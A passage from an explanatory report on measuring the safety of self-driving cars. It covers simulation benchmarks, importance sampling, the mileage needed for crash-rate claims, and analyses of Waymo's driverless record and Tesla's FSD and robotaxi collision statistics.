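Gao and colleagues also compared training methods. They trained openpilot's network on human recordings, then used DAgger, with a program as the teacher, to correct the path on which the policy steered. On 433 AlpaSim scenes, the number with a score of zero fell from 91 to about 35. DAgger improved the steering, and failures from leaving the road or route fell from 56 to 16, but at-fault front collisions stayed at 15. The teacher's corrections never included slowing down. Most of the protection against hitting the car ahead came from a rule-based layer that kept the distance to it, and front collisions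 rose to 76 without that rule. The team chose its method using the same 433 scenes, so the exact figures may overstate how well it works.

### From a score to a crash rate

A policy can score higher on a benchmark without becoming safer. Across the eight methods that Wang and colleagues compared, NAVSIM's progress term predicted the Bench2Drive score better than its collision term did, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.45. The method with the best collision record came fifth on Bench2Drive, which they attribute to its caution. The collision scores were all close to the maximum, which partly explains their weak correlation. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that six policies' rankings on NAVSIM or an older open-loop test didn't hold in scenes at a new site with a pedestrian near the car's path.

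Every simulator is weak at modelling other road users. AlpaSim replays their recorded movements, as Waymo's tests of BC-SAC did. Dauner and colleagues call such traffic excessively aggressive because it ignores the car under test, and IDM traffic unrealistically passive because it sticks rigidly to the middle of its lane. Xiaomi's engineers let the policy in training also drive some of the other cars. This gave only a small benefit on nuPlan, where test traffic follows IDM, but they use that version for real-world deployment because it exposes the policy to more natural interactions.

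Benchmarks also choose their hard situations in different ways. Bench2Drive's designers wrote their scenarios, Waymo picked rare events from recordings, and HUGSIM has four levels of difficulty with increasingly adversarial traffic, according to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026). Du (2022) automated the choice in *Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field*. Each nearby driver could be aggressive or cautious, so five drivers gave 32 combinations. Software then searched for the combination that brought the cars closest together and caused the most accidents.

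Like ChauffeurNet's hand-built scenes, such tests can reveal weaknesses but not a crash rate, which also depends on how often each emergency occurs.

### Accelerated testing

Accelerated testing simulates rare, dangerous situations far more often than they occur on real roads, then gives each result a smaller weight to compensate. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and Feng and others described a version for driverless cars in *Nature* in 2023.

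Let p be the probability of a situation in ordinary driving and q its probability in the test. Each crash in that situation counts as w = p/q crashes, and the estimated crash rate is

(sum of the weights of all crashes) / (number of test miles).

Suppose, with invented figures, that another car cuts in dangerously close once every 10,000 miles, and that the policy crashes in 1% of those cases. The policy would then crash from cut-ins once per million miles on average, so ordinary simulation would have to cover about 10 million miles to produce ten such crashes.

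If the simulator instead stages a cut-in in half of all test miles, ten crashes take about 1,000 cut-ins, or 2,000 miles. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 10 × 0.0002 / 2,000, again one per million miles. The test needs 5,000 times less driving. With ten crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per million miles.

The estimated rate depends on p. If dangerous cut-ins are five times as common as assumed on the roads where the car will drive, the true rate is five times the estimate, and more simulation will not reveal the error. Someone has to measure p from a large amount of ordinary driving.

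The test must also include every kind of danger that matters. In this example, only 1,000 test miles had no cut-in. If the car completed them without a crash, the zero-event bound for all other kinds of crash is 3 per 1,000 miles, or 3,000 per million. The test therefore gives a precise estimate of the risk from cut-ins but leaves the risk from nearly every other danger uncertain. The estimate also omits hazards that the simulator can't produce, like the pedestrians missing from SafetyNet's simulation.

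Finally, the policy has to crash as often in a simulated cut-in as it would in a real one. Checking this requires evidence from real vehicles, which so far concerns milder events. *Sim2Val* (2025) took junctions, bends and stops from road tests of a learned driving policy, replayed two seconds of each and let the simulation continue for eight. Simulated measures such as the car's position in its lane and its distance from the nearest road user correlated highly with those from the real car. This result is encouraging for routine driving over a few seconds, but the comparison didn't cover crash rates. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested how well errors on recorded data predict real driving, but it used a small-scale platform rather than cars on public roads.

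A company could test whether a benchmark predicts safety by scoring several versions of its software on it, then comparing their rates of crashes and takeovers on the same roads. It would need to drive enough miles with each version to tell the rates apart.

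## Waymo's driverless record and the mileage a safety claim needs

A simulator can run a thousand dangerous cut-ins in an afternoon, but crash rates still have to be measured on real streets. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to measure them. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since driven more than 200 times as far with nobody behind the wheel. No other company has published a driverless record of that size, so Waymo's is the best one for studying what a long record can prove.

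### RAND's calculation

Kalra and Paddock took American drivers as their benchmark. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To be 95% confident that a fleet is no deadlier than that, the fleet must drive without a death until its zero-event bound falls to the human rate, which takes

n = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one death occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

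Even if the cars drove 275 million miles without a death, we would still know little about how much safer they were than human drivers. Measuring the difference requires enough deaths to estimate the fleet's death rate. If the fleet has x deaths, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √x, or 1.96/√x as a share of x. Getting that share down to 20% takes 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

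Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than people is harder still, because the two expected counts are so close. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause about 3 deaths and the safer fleet 2.4, a difference that chance easily swamps. Let H be the human rate and A the improvement, so that A is 0.2 for a fleet that is 20% safer. The distance needed is

n = (1 − A) × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (A² × H).

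The 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the risk of declaring the fleet safer when it isn't. The 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For deaths, the required distance is about 11 billion miles. Without the 0.842 it falls to 5 billion, but the test then has only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. Because A is squared, small improvements are impractical to prove, and a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

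Kalra and Paddock repeated the calculations for injuries and for crashes of any kind that reach the police.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the human rate, given a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
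| 20% better than people, with an 80% chance of showing it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Each row corresponds to a fixed number of events at the human rate, which is 3 in the first row, 96 in the second and about 124 in the third. Within a row, the mileage therefore depends only on how rare the event is. Reported crashes are 174 times as common as deaths, so a claim about crashes needs 1/174 as much driving. A fleet can build a convincing record on minor crashes years before it has driven enough to support a firm claim about deaths. Deaths will not necessarily fall in the same proportion as crashes.

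The billions of miles often quoted for claims about deaths apply to modest improvements. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% below the human rate, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that its rate is lower, according to an exact Poisson calculation (the formula above is unreliable for small counts). A large commercial fleet could drive that far.

The human death rate has also changed over time, falling from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock treat it as a known constant, but acknowledge that allowing for uncertainty in it would raise the required mileage further.

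### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo's crash record is a useful benchmark for validation, but it doesn't prove that imitation learning is safe, because Waymo's cars don't drive by imitation alone.

The miles on Waymo's safety page are "rider-only", meaning that no human driver was in the car. The cars can contact Waymo's remote staff for information in confusing situations, so the record reflects the cars' performance with that help available.

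To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates from the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles for a comparison. It then adjusts for where in the county its cars drive, because busy central streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. It introduced this adjustment in January 2025 (Waymo, 2025).

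Adjusting for where the cars drive can reverse a result. In an invented example, people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, so they average 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.8. If the fleet has 3 crashes per million miles, it looks slightly worse than people against the 2.8 average but much better against the adjusted 4.8.

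Human crash counts are also too low, because people don't report all their crashes. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Driverless-car companies, by contrast, have to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag. Waymo corrects the human injury rate for underreporting, which raises it by nearly half. It doesn't correct the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, because it has no good estimate of how many of those go unreported. Any unreported crashes in those categories make human drivers look safer than they are.

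Waymo concentrates on three outcomes:

- any reported injury, to anyone involved in the crash;
- an airbag deployment in any of the vehicles;
- a death, or an injury that the police classed as incapacitating.

It counts crashes regardless of fault, but leaves out those in which nothing touched the Waymo car or the car was parked in a proper space, because police data would not list the car as a crashed vehicle in those cases. Leaving out crashes without contact could hide a case where a Waymo car's manoeuvre made two other cars collide.

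A fleet's record counts every crash involving one of its cars, so the fair human benchmark is crashed vehicles per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so using crashes per mile for people would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

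The human benchmark isn't matched to Waymo's driving in other respects. Official mileage doesn't distinguish day from night, although late-night driving is riskier. None of the cities gets much snow. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo's cars drive better than an alert person in a new one. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general population of cars and 90% fewer than cars from 2018 to 2021, so the age of human drivers' cars evidently explains little of the difference.

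### Results to June 2026

In a June 2026 post, Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles through March, with 94% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Its safety page now covers 271.3 million miles through June. The crash counts in the table below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate | Crashes expected of people | Waymo's crashes | Difference |
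|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Waymo's cars had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a large reduction even allowing for the small count. If the human figure is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. The results have also been stable, and at 170 million miles Waymo reported reductions of 92% for serious injuries, 83% for airbag deployments and 82% for all injuries.

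There is much less evidence for a single city. Waymo's page gives the reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta as 100%. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo's result for the city to March, when its cars had driven 5.4 million miles without such a crash and human drivers would have been expected to have about 1.2. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same result. By June the expected number had risen to 1.9, and the chance of having no such crash was still 15%.

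The improvement also varies a great deal by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. They were in 88 rear-end injury crashes against an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of all their injury crashes. A cautious car can do little about the driver behind it, and its caution may even add to rear-end crashes, which was also a worry about SafetyNet's fallback layer. Waymo counts crashes into cars that have stopped unexpectedly, so the overall average already includes any such increase.

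### The insurance institute's study

Waymo chose the outcomes and adjustments behind all these results, though it publishes the data and its methods have been peer reviewed. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provided an outside check in *Rise of the machines*, a July preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that compared Waymo with human drivers by a different method. Instead of estimating the human crashes missing from police files, they tried to remove the driverless crashes that no ordinary driver would have reported.

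1. They took 1,692 federal crash reports filed by driverless-car companies between July 2021 and December 2024, and merged duplicates to leave 977 incidents.
2. They dropped incidents away from public roads, those with a person driving, those that weren't really crashes (such as a parking barrier coming down on a car) and two with incomplete descriptions. That left 736.
3. They read the description of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the rest.
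4. They kept every "yes" and every "maybe", 159 crashes in all. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car with no driver.

Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles in that period, and people drove about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes known to have caused a non-fatal injury was 81% lower.

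The results for individual crash types and cities are less certain. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than people did, but this figure is based on two crashes. They were hit from behind 40% less often, but the confidence interval includes no difference. Their rate of cyclist crashes was 19% above the human rate, but with only three such crashes, the result is compatible with anything from a large reduction to a large increase. Waymo's own, longer record is better evidence on cyclists, with 9 injury crashes against an expected 65. By city, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but it had only two crashes there.

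The choice of benchmark probably explains much of the weak San Francisco result. The following table shows the two human benchmarks for injury crashes, in crashes per million miles.

| City | People, according to Teoh and colleagues | People, according to Waymo | Waymo's cars, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
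| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 0.52 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes accounts for almost the whole gap between the two benchmarks. In San Francisco it would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap is presumably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive. The gap in San Francisco matters for the headline result because the city supplies more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes that Waymo would expect human drivers to have.

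At Teoh and colleagues' four rates, with no correction for unreported crashes or location, human drivers would have had about 373 injury crashes over Waymo's mileage in those cities. Waymo's cars had about 176, or 53% fewer. This comparison is unfair to Waymo, because central San Francisco is harder to drive in than its suburbs and because Waymo's count includes injuries too slight for anyone to call the police. The finding that Waymo has fewer injury crashes therefore looks secure, but the 82% figure depends heavily on how one city's benchmark was built.

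Teoh and colleagues' study also has weaknesses. It relies on subjective judgments of crashes from short descriptions, some partly blacked out. Its data stop at the end of 2024, and Waymo has driven four-fifths of its miles since then. The study also isn't wholly independent, because the mileage figures come from Waymo, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier helped Waymo researchers write a checklist for studies of this kind.

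The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, which accounts for some of the reduction in injuries because there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as injuries did.

No other company can be checked this way, because none publishes its driverless mileage and no federal rule requires it to. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had 41 driverless crashes that met the same criteria, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without its mileage. IIHS president David Harkey concludes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

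### What can be claimed about deaths

At RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused 2.4 deaths over the 220 million miles of the June update, and 3.0 over the 271.3 million miles to the end of June. Even if nobody had died in any crash with a Waymo car, 271.3 million miles would be just short of the 275 million that RAND says are needed to show at 95% confidence that the cars were no deadlier than human drivers.

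However, RAND's rate covers all American roads, including freeways, and counts people killed, whereas Waymo's record counts cars involved, so it isn't the right rate for this fleet. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer match. In the urban areas they studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over the 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in fatal crashes about six times over Waymo's present mileage.

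| Waymo cars in fatal crashes | Chance of so few, if they were as deadly as human drivers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but includes them in its category of serious injury or worse. That category contains three crashes, so at most three of the crashes Waymo has classified were fatal. (Waymo lists a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.) The record would support a claim that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers only if there was no more than one fatal crash. The federal data show none up to December 2024, but human drivers would have been expected to have only about one in those 50 million miles.

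Waymo says that it hasn't driven enough to detect a significant difference in deaths. It points instead to a study in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths of the kinds human drivers cause, since the software doesn't drink, speed or look at a phone. But because the study only covered crashes caused by people, it can't rule out fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

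Waymo can fairly claim far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, including far fewer serious ones, but it can't yet quantify any difference in deaths. If its cars are about 80% less deadly than human drivers, another few hundred million miles should be enough to show it. That would take one to two years at the present pace of over 4 million miles a week.

### Failures that the averages leave out

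A driverless car can cause harm or break the law without crashing, and a crash rate misses those cases. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance in Austin in March 2026. If a patient had died because of the delay, the federal crash data would probably not have included the death.

Recalls also reveal problems that don't show up in average crash rates. In 2024, Waymo recalled its software after one of its cars hit a utility pole in Phoenix. It issued another recall in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Every American state forbids this because children may be crossing, but it doesn't add to the crash rate unless the car hits someone. A software fault like this can do more harm than one bad human driver, because every car in the fleet has it and may repeat it every school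 day until someone notices.

This also makes the confidence intervals less reliable, because they depend on crashes happening independently. A shared fault can hurt no one for a hundred million miles and then hurt several people in a month, perhaps because schools have reopened or the company has entered a new city.

A single crash can matter more than any average. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, has opened an inquiry into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone. The child's injuries were minor, and in the tables above the case would be one more injury crash among nearly 200. The investigators want to know why the car hit the child, which the tables don't show. One crash each was enough to shut down the self-driving programmes at Uber and Cruise, as Teoh and colleagues recount. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian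 in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's vehicles keep to urban roads the company has already mapped. The benchmark matches human driving to those roads, so the comparison is fair, but it provides no evidence about safety on rural roads in winter.

### When the software changes

Waymo's 271 million miles span many versions of its software and more than one generation of hardware. Some date from 2020, when Waymo used a system that no longer carries passengers. Waymo pools all the miles because smaller groups would give less certain results. It notes that safety researchers commonly pool data this way, even across manufacturers, when they study features such as automatic braking.

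The pooled crash rate is a fair measure of the fleet's record so far, but a much weaker measure of how safe the current version is. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes and ran for 10 million miles before anyone noticed, the pooled rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles, a change that few readers would question.

The fleet does better if its engineers look at each release separately, but how much better again depends on how rare the event is. For about an 80% chance of detecting a doubled crash rate, they need roughly the mileage that would produce nine crashes at the old rate. For injury crashes that's 13 million miles, a little over three weeks at Waymo's pace. Its cars have been involved in three serious-injury crashes, so detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 800 million miles, or nearly four years. No release will stay in service that long, so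 the doubling could go undetected for as long as the version is in use. Engineers could detect a release as dangerous as the average human driver within weeks, but only after people had been hurt, since it would have about three serious crashes in its first 14 million miles.

How much an old version's miles count as evidence for a new version's safety depends on what changed. If engineers correct a speed limit on one street, nearly all of the earlier evidence still applies. Retraining a neural network can invalidate more of it, because adjusting the network's parameters to fix one situation can unintentionally change its behaviour in others. This is a problem for imitation learning, where the usual remedy for a failure is to collect more demonstrations and retrain.

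Waymo approves each release before it reaches the road, based on tests of the vehicle, its driving and its operation, and on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. It uses the crash record to check whether this approval process works. This is a sensible use of old miles, because they provide little direct evidence about the newest version but some evidence about the people and tests that approved it.

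The sample size for that inference is the number of releases. If 30 substantially different versions had passed the process and none had turned out badly, the zero-event bound on the share of bad releases would be about 10%, and driving the thirtieth version for another hundred million miles would not lower it.

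## Tesla: from supervised driving to driverless taxis

Tesla's cars rely more openly on imitation than Waymo's, and far more of them are on the road. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates in cities and on motorways while the owner stays responsible for taking over. By October 2026, owners had driven more than 16 billion kilometres (10 billion miles) with it, according to *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. In January 2026, Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, and by mid-October it had counted about 5 million driverless kilometres (3.1 million miles). The supervised record is over 3,000 times as long, but it doesn't show that the driverless cars are safe, because the supervised cars had a person responsible for taking over.

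### How much of Tesla's driving is imitation

Tesla's *Article 39*, a file of evidence prepared for European regulators, describes a neural network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, credits human data with teaching the cars subtle judgements, such as whether to drive through a puddle or go around it on the wrong side of an empty road.

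*Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) describes a single network that takes in video from eight cameras, along with the car's speed, audio and navigation instructions, and outputs steering and acceleration. It replaces the kind of separate perception and planning programs that Waymo and Lyft used. Tesla's fleet can produce about 500 years of driving every day, but most of it is uneventful, so Tesla collects only the unusual parts, such as a fire engine crossing a junction. This helps with the shortage of dangerous situations in ordinary recordings, which was a problem for the ChauffeurNet team.

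Tesla also trains its system on sources other than human driving. In the same talk, Elluswamy describes the correct action as the one "the human took or whatever optimized the reward", which suggests that Tesla also uses reinforcement learning. According to the release notes for FSD version 15, reprinted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the part of the network that interprets images learned from millions of internet videos. Tesla doesn't say in these statements how much each source contributes. Its crash record is therefore evidence about a mixture of methods, of which imitation is evidently a large part.

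Takeovers can also provide test cases for new policies. Elluswamy describes an owner who took over because the car was passing too close to a pedestrian. Engineers recreated the scene in a simulator, a neural network that generates what the cameras would see after each action, and checked that a newer policy kept its distance. HG-DAgger would instead have used the owner's steering as training data.

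### What a supervised mile measures

Suppose the policy would crash c times per million miles if nobody ever intervened, and the driver fails to prevent a share m of those crashes. Let d be the rate of crashes that the driver adds, for example by grabbing the wheel and swerving into the next lane. The crash rate in the supervised record is then

r = c × m + d.

Tesla's file lists 382 major collisions, those that set off an airbag or a similar device, over 1.91 billion miles of FSD driving in North America from January to October 2025. That makes r about 0.2 per million miles. If d is zero and drivers prevent nine crashes out of ten, the policy alone would have 2 major collisions per million miles. If they prevent 99 out of 100, it would have 20. People driving Teslas themselves had about 0.5. The same supervised record is therefore compatible with a policy that is four times as dangerous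 as a human driver and with one that is 40 times as dangerous. (These figures are too pessimistic for crashes that no driver could prevent, such as being hit from behind at a red light.)

More supervised miles make the estimate of r more precise but don't separate c from m. The policy can improve or get worse without changing r. For example, if engineers halve the policy's errors and drivers become half as attentive in response, r may stay the same.

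Tesla makes much the same point in its own defence, arguing that nobody should judge FSD on its manoeuvres alone because the driver's ability to take over and the camera that monitors the driver also contribute to the low collision rate. That is a reasonable way to assess a supervised product, but it also means that the collision rate can't be applied to a car with no driver.

Some evidence suggests that the policy has improved. Tesla reports that drivers disengage FSD less often than before, while major collisions on busier town roads fell from 0.67 per million miles in 2024 to 0.38 in 2025. If drivers intervene less and still crash less, the most likely explanation is a better policy. On highways, the collision rate rose from 0.10 to 0.12, which could easily be due to chance.

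Tesla's European tests come closer to measuring the policy alone, because Tesla trains its test drivers to intervene as little as possible, though they can still take over when they have to. Tesla reports no collisions "due to" FSD's performance in 793,000 miles across eight countries. Zero collisions over that distance gives an upper bound of 3.8 per million miles, which is over seven times the rate of major collisions for people driving Teslas in North America. Counting only collisions "due to" FSD's performance is also more lenient than the North American count, which includes collisions regardless of fault.

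### How well people supervise

The share m depends on whether people stay alert and react in time. In experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer step around a blank dial and reported its occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second.

A test-track experiment by Trent Victor and colleagues, published in 2018, is much closer to supervising FSD than watching a blank dial is. The 76 participants supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for about half an hour. Then a stationary car or a large rubbish bag appeared in the lane ahead, and the automation didn't respond. The drivers had been told about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road, but 21 of them (28%) still hit the object while looking straight at it. The 95% confidence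 interval for that rate is about 19% to 39%.

Drivers who do respond may need some time. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to take back control at 70 miles per hour, and reported in 2017 that they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The drivers faced no emergency or time limit, so these aren't reaction times to a hazard, but they show how much people differ in how long they take to feel ready to drive. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 780 metres in 25 seconds.

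Tesla argues that its own drivers stay attentive. Over two months in late 2025, FSD made 513 million lane changes in North America, and the monitoring system had warned the driver in the seven seconds beforehand in only 2.5% of them. That is still about 13 million lane changes. Tesla also found signs of fatigue 67% less often on highways with FSD than in manual driving. But it didn't match the two groups for time of day, and people may use FSD on different trips from those they drive themselves.

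Tesla's most direct evidence comes from 28,307 lane changes by its European test drivers. With FSD driving, drivers checked a mirror, side window or screen before the car crossed the line about 92% of the time. In manual driving, the figure was 91% for lane changes to the left and 81% to the right. This is good evidence that the drivers looked. But Victor and colleagues' participants were also looking, and more than a quarter of them still failed to act, apparently because they expected the car to cope.

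None of these experiments gives a value of m for FSD. An owner whose car makes a mistake every day may be more wary than someone who has had a perfect half-hour on a test track. As mistakes become rarer, the owner's situation will become more like that of the person on the test track. Tesla has made the monitoring less strict for drivers who choose the faster driving styles in version 15, according to its release notes.

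### Tesla's comparison with human driving

Tesla advertises that cars using FSD have about seven times fewer major collisions than the average American car. To estimate the average, Tesla starts with a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. It divides the miles that all American vehicles drove by the estimated number of vehicles in those crashes to get the average distance per major collision. The federal data have no suitable split between highways and other roads, so Tesla uses the ratio from its own manually driven cars.

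Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, lists many problems with this comparison in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025). Three of them seem especially important.

The crash definitions differ, so the human figure includes crashes that Tesla would not count as major for its own cars, such as those in which a car needed towing but no airbag went off.

The cars also differ in age, since the average American car is over 12 years old and lacks safety features that new cars have. On Tesla's highway figures from late 2025, cars using FSD went 8.9 million miles per major collision, compared with 5 million for Teslas with modern safety features and a person driving, and 1.5 million for the American average. Cars using FSD therefore went 5.9 times as far per major collision as the average American car but only 1.8 times as far as the Teslas driven by people, so most of the advertised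 advantage comes from the car and its owner rather than from FSD.

Owners and roads may differ too. Teslas built before 2014 are about as old as the average car and have no active safety features, yet off the highway they go 776,000 miles per major collision, compared with 505,000 for the average car. Age can't explain that gap. Owners of these Teslas may drive more carefully or on safer streets, or Tesla may miss some of their crashes.

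The comparison within Tesla's own fleet is much better, because both sides use the same sensors and crash definition. The table gives major collisions per million miles in North America from January to October 2025.

| Road | FSD, supervised | Person driving, with active safety features | Difference | Person driving an early Tesla without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% | 0.643 |
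| Main through road | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% | 1.390 |
| Busier town road | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% | 1.483 |
| Local street | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% | 2.058 |

Owners did 63% of their FSD driving on highways, compared with 46% of their manual driving, so pooling all roads overstates FSD's advantage. The pooled major collision rate is 61% lower for FSD than for manual driving. If people had driven the same mix of roads as FSD, they would have had about 753 major collisions. FSD had 382, which is 49% fewer. The mix of roads therefore accounts for about a fifth of the apparent advantage.

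Driving conditions still differ within each type of road. Tesla acknowledges that it couldn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or difficult situations such as roadworks, and that drivers may choose to use FSD where driving is easier. If an owner turns FSD off in heavy rain and then crashes, the crash counts against manual driving. For this selection to explain the whole 49%, conditions during manual driving would have to be about twice as dangerous as those during FSD driving on the same type of road. An effect that large seems unlikely from selection alone, but nobody has measured it.

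Crashes just after a takeover are also difficult to classify. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes if it was active in the 30 seconds before. If FSD gets the car into a dangerous situation and the driver takes over six seconds before impact, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. Koopman also knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data, because the impact had destroyed the equipment that would have sent it. Such missing data could affect both sides of the comparison, so its effect on the difference is hard to predict.

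Later totals don't resolve these questions. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions over roughly 4.4 billion miles in North America, or one every 5.3 million miles. The additional miles make the rate more precise, but they don't make the two groups of drivers more alike.

Tesla could largely fix the selection problem by making FSD unavailable to consenting owners on randomly chosen days and comparing all their driving on those days with all their driving on other days. The result would show whether offering FSD to drivers prevents crashes, but not how the car would perform without a driver supervising it.

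### Federal investigations

A system can perform well on average and still fail repeatedly in one kind of situation, and NHTSA's investigations concern such situations. In October 2024, the agency opened an inquiry into FSD in reduced visibility after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a closer examination of a suspected defect that can lead it to seek a recall.

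Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* reports that NHTSA's second inquiry, from October 2025, covers about 2.9 million vehicles and concerns traffic violations, including possible failures to obey signals and stop signs. NHTSA cited 58 reports of violations when it opened the inquiry, including 14 that involved crashes. Crash rates don't include violations that don't end in a crash, whether the car runs a red light or has the school-bus fault that Waymo recalled. A supervising driver has perhaps a second or two to notice that the car isn't slowing.

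NHTSA is also investigating a fatal crash in Texas in June 2026, in which a Tesla hit a house. The crash is not evidence for or against FSD's driving policy until investigators establish whether FSD was on, what the driver did, and whether FSD or the driver could have prevented it.

Investigators can examine how the same failure occurs across many cars, which a collision rate per million miles doesn't show. They might find, for example, that the cameras are unreliable in low sun. Without a supervising driver to take over, a car has to detect that problem itself and stop. An open investigation doesn't establish a defect, however, and complaint counts can't be turned into a rate.

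### Three million driverless miles

Tesla's robotaxi service began in June 2025 with an employee on board each car as a safety monitor. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* counts 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles over the first eight months, nearly all of them with monitors. That is one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla estimates that the average driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles, about four times that distance.

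Like Tesla's own comparison with ordinary cars, this one is unfair, but here the bias is against Tesla. Robotaxi companies have to report even trivial contacts, and only 22% of the automated-vehicle crashes in the IIHS study met its criteria for crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. If the same share applied to Tesla's 14 crashes, about three would count, or one every 260,000 miles. Jalopnik gives the human rate of police-reported crashes as about one every 500,000 miles, but with only three Tesla crashes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

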